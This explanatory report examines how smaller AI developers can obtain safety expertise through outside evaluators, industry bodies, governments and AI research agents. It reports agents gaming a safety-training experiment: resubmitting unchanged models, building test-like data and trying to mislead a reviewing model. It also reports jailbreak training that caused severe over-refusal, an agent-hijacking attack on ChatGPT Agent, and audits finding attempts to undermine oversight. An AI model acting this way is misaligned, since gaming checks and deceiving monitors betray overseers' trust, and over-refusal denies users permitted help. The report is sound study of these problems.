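| Goodfire | Analyses models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Terms are vague, promising "deep access" |
| METR | Assesses alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
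| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones is probably the least neutral of the critics, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

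The programme has a drawback for smaller developers, because Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months and anyone it sends there can't help another company during that time. But the evaluators will come away more skilled, and they plan to publish some of what they find. Transluce's report on gaps in alignment tests could be particularly useful to a smaller lab, whose own tests may well have the same gaps.

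Secrecy also limits how much skill the evaluators can pass on. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Some of this secrecy is justified, because details of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. But a smaller developer building its own monitoring system would probably learn more from the full report than from the summary, and the evaluators can't share the full report with it.

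### Judging work that nobody on the staff could do

A developer without experts may have trouble telling a good evaluation from a poor one. If the evaluator finds no problems, the model may be safe or the evaluator may have been careless. The developer also has a reason to prefer a careless evaluator, since a clean report lets it release its product.

Disclosure standards partly make up for the missing skill. SecureBio's report listed the four days it had received for its evaluation alongside the 20 that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. A reader can recognize that shortfall without knowing any biology. AEF-1 also includes questions about conflicts of interest, and a client could ask every evaluator it considers to answer the same questions before signing a contract.

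A client can also plant faults to estimate how many weaknesses an evaluator missed. Suppose a downstream team hides 10 weaknesses in a test copy of its chatbot, such as a file of invented customer records that the chatbot should never reveal. The evaluator finds 4 of them, along with 12 real weaknesses. If it finds real weaknesses at the same 40 per cent rate, the chatbot has about 30, and the evaluator missed about 18. A competent programmer could set this up in a day or two. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, which is likely when a novice chooses them.

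This check doesn't work nearly as well for dangerous capabilities, because a small team can't easily plant a hidden talent for hacking in a model. The team could instead ask the evaluator to test a public model that other specialists have already examined, and see whether the scores are similar.

An evaluator's financial dependence on a client can also distort its results. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud there. Many AI evaluators are small enough to depend on one or two clients. A smaller developer would rarely pay enough to influence an evaluator this way, but the evaluator it hires might depend on income from the company that built the model being tested.

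Some lawmakers want governments to license evaluators. Fathom has proposed independent verification organisations, which a government would authorise to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor signed two bills in September 2026, one setting up a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would use them nationally. Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients happy. He has a stake in the idea, since Fathom helped draft language for the federal bill. Still, a good licensing system would save inexperienced clients much of the work of judging evaluators themselves.

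After a good evaluation, the developer still has to fix the problems it found. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses they found in its live safeguards, but neither organisation had checked. A smaller developer might not know how to fix a similar weakness, or might wrongly think it had. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside tests "can't change companies' behavior" without other measures, such as a duty to fix what the tests reveal.

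A smaller developer could build its own skill by asking an outside evaluator to review its tests rather than run new ones. METR reviewed OpenAI's work this way in 2025, recommending changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to assess the risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. A review probably takes less of the evaluator's time than a full test, and the developer's staff learn what they did wrong.

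### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry body for safety at the leading labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It develops shared practices, publishes some reports, and helped set up a research fund of about $10 million. Its members have agreed to tell each other about weaknesses and threats. Smaller developers can read the reports but miss the private exchanges, which are more likely to include tacit knowledge.

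Cybersecurity has a similar split. Specialists often publish general advice but share the details of how to carry it out only with smaller groups they trust. Nuclear industry bodies go further by arranging visits between plants so that staff can compare how they work. These visits resemble the Moscow physicist's stay in Glasgow. They work partly because every plant owner can belong to the same body, and partly because an accident at one plant damages the reputation of all the others.

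In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the findings. Neither needed secret access, so a leading lab could run the same tests on a smaller lab's public model and give the smaller lab an expert result for free. The leading lab might also benefit if it wanted to know how capable freely available models had become. But a smaller lab might reasonably distrust a competitor's test, particularly if the result was bad.

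Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body in September 2026, according to Rubio-Licht. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had suggested modelling it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. If the three companies design its tests around their own staff and computers, smaller developers may find the tests hard to use. Smaller developers would have more influence if they joined.

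Smaller developers could also set up their own association. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed someone, and more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe how this grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects everything from cars to medical devices. If 20 downstream companies shared a team of five specialists, each would pay a quarter of one specialist's salary. An association that also insured its members would have a reason to inspect them properly, because it would lose money when it missed a fault. Such an association would work best for companies with similar products, such as banks with customer chatbots. It would do less for smaller labs whose models might help someone build a weapon, because no small association could insure against that.

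### Help from governments

Government institutes employ many specialists who have no product to sell. The institutes' free software, such as the UK's Inspect, can't interpret test results, so a developer would also need access to their staff, who have worked closely with leading labs.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what government specialists can do. Staff from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses impossible to exploit. They then combined the weaknesses with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

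A security expert might have found the weaknesses and stopped there, and an AI expert might have missed them. Few smaller developers employ both, so they would gain a lot from a team like this. OpenAI could use the findings quickly because it had people who understood them.

Governments can also work through private companies. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, announced an agreement with CAISI's predecessor under which "AI builders of any size" could have their models tested and choose whether to share the results with the government. This is the company's own description, and a developer that is eligible for a test may not be able to afford it or know what to do with the score. But developers can ask for a test without risking an official penalty.

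The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that release general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. According to Koivula and Tlaie, the code requires independent assessment in some cases, with an exception for companies that have looked properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Small and medium-sized firms can comply in simpler ways and can ask the EU's AI Office for support.

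The AI Office's offer of support could be valuable, but the office may not have the staff to provide much of it. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, says the office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards on AI systems that manipulate people, and that non-profits have stepped in to help. Founders Pledge was raising money for those non-profits, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. But METR has a contract to give the office technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so the office does buy in some of its expertise. A small firm that asked the office for help might have to wait for the same few specialists.

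### Rules that leave out small developers

California's law on advanced models imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Illinois Senate Bill 315 uses the same threshold.

One argument for an exemption is that safety duties have large fixed costs. If writing a safety framework, running the tests and paying an outside evaluator costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 25 per cent for one earning $20 million. The smaller company might close, or produce the documents without doing the work behind them. Much of the spending would also be wasted if the smaller company builds products on a model that a larger company has already tested.

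The argument against exempting low-revenue developers is that revenue measures what a company can pay and is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A lab that gives its model away may earn very little. The best open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones, and a lab can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Exempting that lab leaves its model unchecked, even though the lab may have nobody who could test it properly.

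The exemption therefore makes more sense for downstream teams than for smaller labs with strong models. A legislature could require testing based on what a model can do and have a public institute run the test when the developer can't afford it. A rough first test would be enough to decide which models need a full one, and a single institute could run that first test for many labs. Taxpayers would pay part of a private company's development costs, but this may be cheaper than dealing with the consequences of a dangerous release.

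#### The competition objection

Some critics think rules that require a lot of expertise mainly protect large companies. UDN's *AI巨頭倡業界自律 專家指安全規範恐成大公司護城河*, a Chinese-language summary of an Associated Press report, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market research firm PitchBook. He argues that large AI companies can use a reputation for safety to win over investors and chip makers, creating what he calls a moat that makes it harder for smaller competitors to grow. Following safety rules also takes staff, computing power and evaluations, which large companies can more easily afford.

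OpenAI and Anthropic both supported California's two bills on independent verification, which gives some basis to the suspicion that large developers back such rules to burden smaller competitors. Their support could also be sincere, and companies often prefer one clear set of rules to uncertainty. The revenue thresholds exempt small developers from the legal duties, which weakens the objection, but they offer less protection from customers' demands. If hospitals and banks come to expect an independent evaluation of any model they buy, a smaller lab will need one even if the law doesn't require it, and it will be competing for evaluators with companies that have already booked them for months.

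Expecting labs to get outside evaluations could help smaller labs if evaluations were easy to get. A well-known company can rely partly on its name, while a good report from a licensed evaluator might persuade a hospital to try a lab it had never heard of. Whether rules that demand a lot of expertise protect large firms therefore depends a lot on the supply of evaluators and whether small labs can afford them.

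## Can AI agents do the skilled work for smaller developers?

Outside evaluators are scarce partly because a specialist can test only one company's model at a time. Copies of an AI agent can work for many companies at once, so a developer that can't hire a specialist might be able to rent an agent instead. Agents can already do most of the engineering in AI research, and they can improve a model's safety training when they have a reliable score to optimize. They are much worse at deciding what to measure and whether a result is good enough, and inexperienced teams struggle with the same decisions. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and academic researchers who set up the agents themselves, so it doesn't show how well agents would work for a novice team.

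### Copying a skill

*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) calls a trained model's know-how "tacit machine knowledge". Like a person's skill, it is hard to put into words, but anyone who has the model can copy the skill by copying the file. Human skill usually spreads slowly, through people working together. A Moscow physicist, for example, had to go to Glasgow to pass on his way of hanging a sapphire crystal, while a model with a comparable skill could start work in a thousand laboratories on the same day.

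The main example is NotCo, a food company whose software, Giuseppe, designs plant-based versions of animal products. One early recipe for milk contained dill and came out green. Giuseppe had plenty of data about ingredients but lacked knowledge that every chef took for granted. NotCo's chefs then tasted and corrected its recipes and fed their judgments back into the software, which the company now sells to other food companies as a service.

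Anyone could see that the milk was green, but a mistake in safety training can be much harder to spot. Aaron Chatterji is also OpenAI's chief economist, and OpenAI benefits if companies believe that models can share expertise. The paper says OpenAI did not support the work.

### Training away known failures

The best evidence that agents can do skilled safety work comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, a size that a downstream team might well use.

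| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap the agents closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
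| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
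| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's belief instead of sticking to the truth | 26% |

For each failure, the work went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods, with a recipe for each.
2. Five more agents worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before training anything.
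3. Another AI model read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the result. The agent saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

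share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed, so they couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 50 per cent but the geometric mean is 30 per cent. If any benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero.

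For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Many smaller developers can afford to use AI agents for this work. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 the researchers would have paid one human expert for eight hours.

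The agents also relied heavily on published work. Nearly all their methods for sycophancy followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent, though they ran each version only once. In the absorptive capacity model, a developer that rented such an agent would have a higher γ without doing more research of its own, at least for failures that have good benchmarks.

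#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They spent up to eight hours on each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

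Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw a score each time. The best of 150 noisy results is also likely to be partly luck. A fairer comparison would have given the human researchers the same feedback and several days to use it.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference look larger, with agents closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception and human researchers 20 per cent. In the paper, the best human idea for deception seems to have closed about half the gap, so the 20 per cent is probably an average over all the human ideas.

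More importantly for smaller developers, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If this holds up, a developer with good benchmarks may not need a specialist to suggest training methods, though it would still need someone to supply the benchmarks.

### What the experts did first

Before the agents started, the researchers chose the failures and looked for several benchmarks for each. They read about 25 questions and 25 model answers from every benchmark to check that the answer key was right and that a bad score came from the bad behaviour and not from confusion. Each failure had four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, which comes to 200 to 300 items per failure. A small team could read that many in a few days, but it would need some experience to tell a model that is lying from one that has misunderstood the question.

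Without this preparation, the agents' results were poor. In one test, a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. Of the two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made the model 12 per cent worse on the other.

A similar test on jailbreaks produced severe over-refusal. On two benchmarks, methods that failed the researchers' over-refusal check scored far higher than methods that passed it. On one of the benchmarks, the scores were 80 per cent and 29 per cent. The worst methods answered as few as 6 per cent of harmless requests. A novice who used one well-known jailbreak benchmark and no over-refusal check would probably have picked one of these methods and thought it excellent.

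Even the researchers' own checks missed some damage. They rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general ability, but their samples were so small that they could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and five lowered its score by 9.5 to 12 points. A bank might care more about that loss than about a modest gain in honesty.

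The researchers have published their code and benchmarks, so another developer can reuse much of this preparation for the same ten failures. It gets little help with other failures, such as a chatbot helping a customer send her savings to a fraudster. Chen and colleagues say that without benchmarks the agents have no target to work toward. Agents may not be able to create the missing benchmarks soon, since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed in its November 2026 tests.

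### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied what agents do when no program can score their work. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, so the answers could not be found online. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and as much computing power as the papers' authors thought the question needed. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference.

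The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did very well in the Anthropic study, but the authors rejected both papers. One scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken graphics processor set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

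The agents' judgment was the problem. One had to design a method for detecting when a model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. It tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Feedback did not help the agents much. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of designing better experiments. When the reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Some users of fairness toolkits had similarly picked the measure that made their model look fair.

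The study's sample was small, at two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and got similar results, though newer models may do better.

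A smaller developer usually needs to apply a published method, which takes much less originality than writing a conference paper. The study's results are fairly encouraging for that kind of work, much of which is setting up software and running experiments. But the developer would also rely on the agent to choose suitable data and decide when to stop. If the agent tries a safety method on a few hand-picked examples and gives up, a novice may conclude that the method doesn't work.

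The best agents may also be unavailable to smaller developers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. A company can easily copy the skill of a model it owns, but everyone else needs the company's permission to use it.

### Agents that audit other models

Smaller developers can also use agents for testing. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free program, built on the UK institute's Inspect, that tests models for bad behaviour. According to The Decoder, the user describes the scenarios to test in ordinary language. An "auditor" agent then holds conversations with the model, sometimes giving it simulated tools, and a "judge" agent scores the transcripts. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

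Chen and colleagues used Petri to check their agents' work. For jailbreaks, they told the auditor to invent a new disguise for a clearly harmful request. The judge scored the model's worst answer from 1 to 10, where 1 meant a clear refusal, 5 to 7 meaningful but partial help, and 8 or more concrete help that someone could act on.

At the bank, Petri could turn the fraud staff's descriptions of scams into hundreds of test conversations, with the auditor playing worried customers. The staff would still have to tell the judge when the chatbot should warn the customer, ask questions, or just help.

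Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 scenario descriptions and found deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and cooperation with misuse. This shows that Petri can find serious problems, but not how many it misses. A developer could estimate that number by having a person and Petri test the same model separately and comparing their lists of failures, as one can with two human red-teamers.

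*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a related tool. Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly, while Bloom generates many scenarios to measure how often one behaviour, chosen by the user, occurs and how severe it is. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own labels, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

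This is useful evidence about the scoring, though it comes from the people who built the tool. It does not show that Bloom does as well as a skilled human auditor, or that a novice would ask it to measure the right thing. Bloom does help with outdated tests. Anthropic notes that evaluations take a long time to develop and can leak into the training data of later models. A small team that could not write a new set of prompts every few months could have Bloom generate one.

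Other agents can repair the failures. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released A3, a free agent that trains a model to reduce problems such as sycophancy and political bias with "minimal human intervention". A team could use Petri to find a problem, Bloom to measure it and A3 to correct it, even if no one on staff knew how to do any of the three.

### Explaining what experts do

Agents might also help people learn the skill themselves. Experts often can't explain their own decisions, but a language model can study those decisions and try to explain them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests this with mathematics tutoring.

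The researchers used 700 real conversations in which a pupil aged roughly 6 to 11 had made a mistake. Each came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read some of these examples and wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared its steps with a three-step guide that an earlier study had developed by interviewing expert teachers.

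The participants were Americans recruited online who had never tutored mathematics. Each saw three worked examples and either one kind of guidance or none, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. The final groups had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o's guidance brought the novices' scores closer to the experts' than the experts' own guidance did.

The result supports Polanyi, since the experts' behaviour contained something useful that their explanations left out. But the model mainly picked up how experts communicate, which may be easier to learn than how they diagnose a mistake. The scores measured how useful, caring and human the replies sounded, not whether any pupil learned more mathematics.

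Safety work is very different from tutoring. A tutor's reply is a few sentences long, while interpreting a failed hacking test may mean reading hours of transcripts. Still, the method could be worth trying on simpler safety decisions. A leading lab could publish a thousand test failures with its experts' decisions about each one, such as whether to extend the time limit, rewrite the instructions or accept the failure. A language model might then extract rules the experts never thought to write down. Smaller developers can't do this alone because they don't have the experts' decisions.

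### Checking the agent's work

A team that uses an AI agent to make up for a missing skill may also lack the skill to notice when the agent does the job badly. The team may have the same problem with an outside evaluator, but an evaluator has a reputation to protect, and the team can ask about its earlier clients.

Agents sometimes break the rules too. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten built training data that imitated the test, and eight tried to mislead the AI model that reviewed their plans. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but the researchers had designed the experiment to catch it. A small team that simply told an agent to raise a safety score might not check for cheating.

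Having a second AI model check the first one's work helps less if both tend to miss the same faults. Suppose an agent misses 20 of the 100 faults in a chatbot. A second checker that also misses a fifth of faults, but independently of the first, would miss about 4 of those 20. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the first, it would miss all 20.

In the Anthropic study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, acted as auditor and judged the conversations. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, especially since Sonnet 5 was the slightly weaker model. But the agents were optimising the same kind of Petri score that the researchers used to measure success. If Claude models tend to overlook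 some subtle form of dishonesty, the score would miss it. Anthropic has also warned that AI judges can favour models from their own company. Using a judge from another company should reduce this problem, although models trained on similar text probably still miss some of the same things.

Checking an agent's work is often easier than doing it. Training a model to resist jailbreaks takes skill, but most people can tell whether a model has explained how to make a weapon, even if they can't tell whether the explanation would work. A novice team can also copy some of the safeguards in the Anthropic study, such as keeping one test where the agent can't read it, making the agent describe its method before it sees any results, and running the final test several times.

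Kirgis and colleagues found some support for this reply. The AI reviewers' verdicts were better than the agents' papers, which suggests that models are better at criticising research than at producing it. But both papers were bad, so the result doesn't rule out that the reviewers reject everything. The reviewers were also milder than the human experts, and buried the most serious criticisms among minor ones, so a novice would not know which to act on.

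An agent's work is easier to check on some tasks than on others. In a hacking test, an agent can look for tools and instructions that raise the model's score. If it finds them, the developer can confirm each new success by reading the transcript. If it finds none, a human specialist still might. Agents are therefore more useful for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. Chen and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bowkis and others that automated safety research is riskiest where flawed human judgment lets the agents' errors pass.

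A smaller developer could pay an outside specialist to check the parts it can't check itself. The specialist would choose the benchmarks, read a sample of the questions and answers, and look through the final transcripts, while agents did the training and testing. This might take a few days instead of several months, so the same small pool of specialists could serve many more developers.
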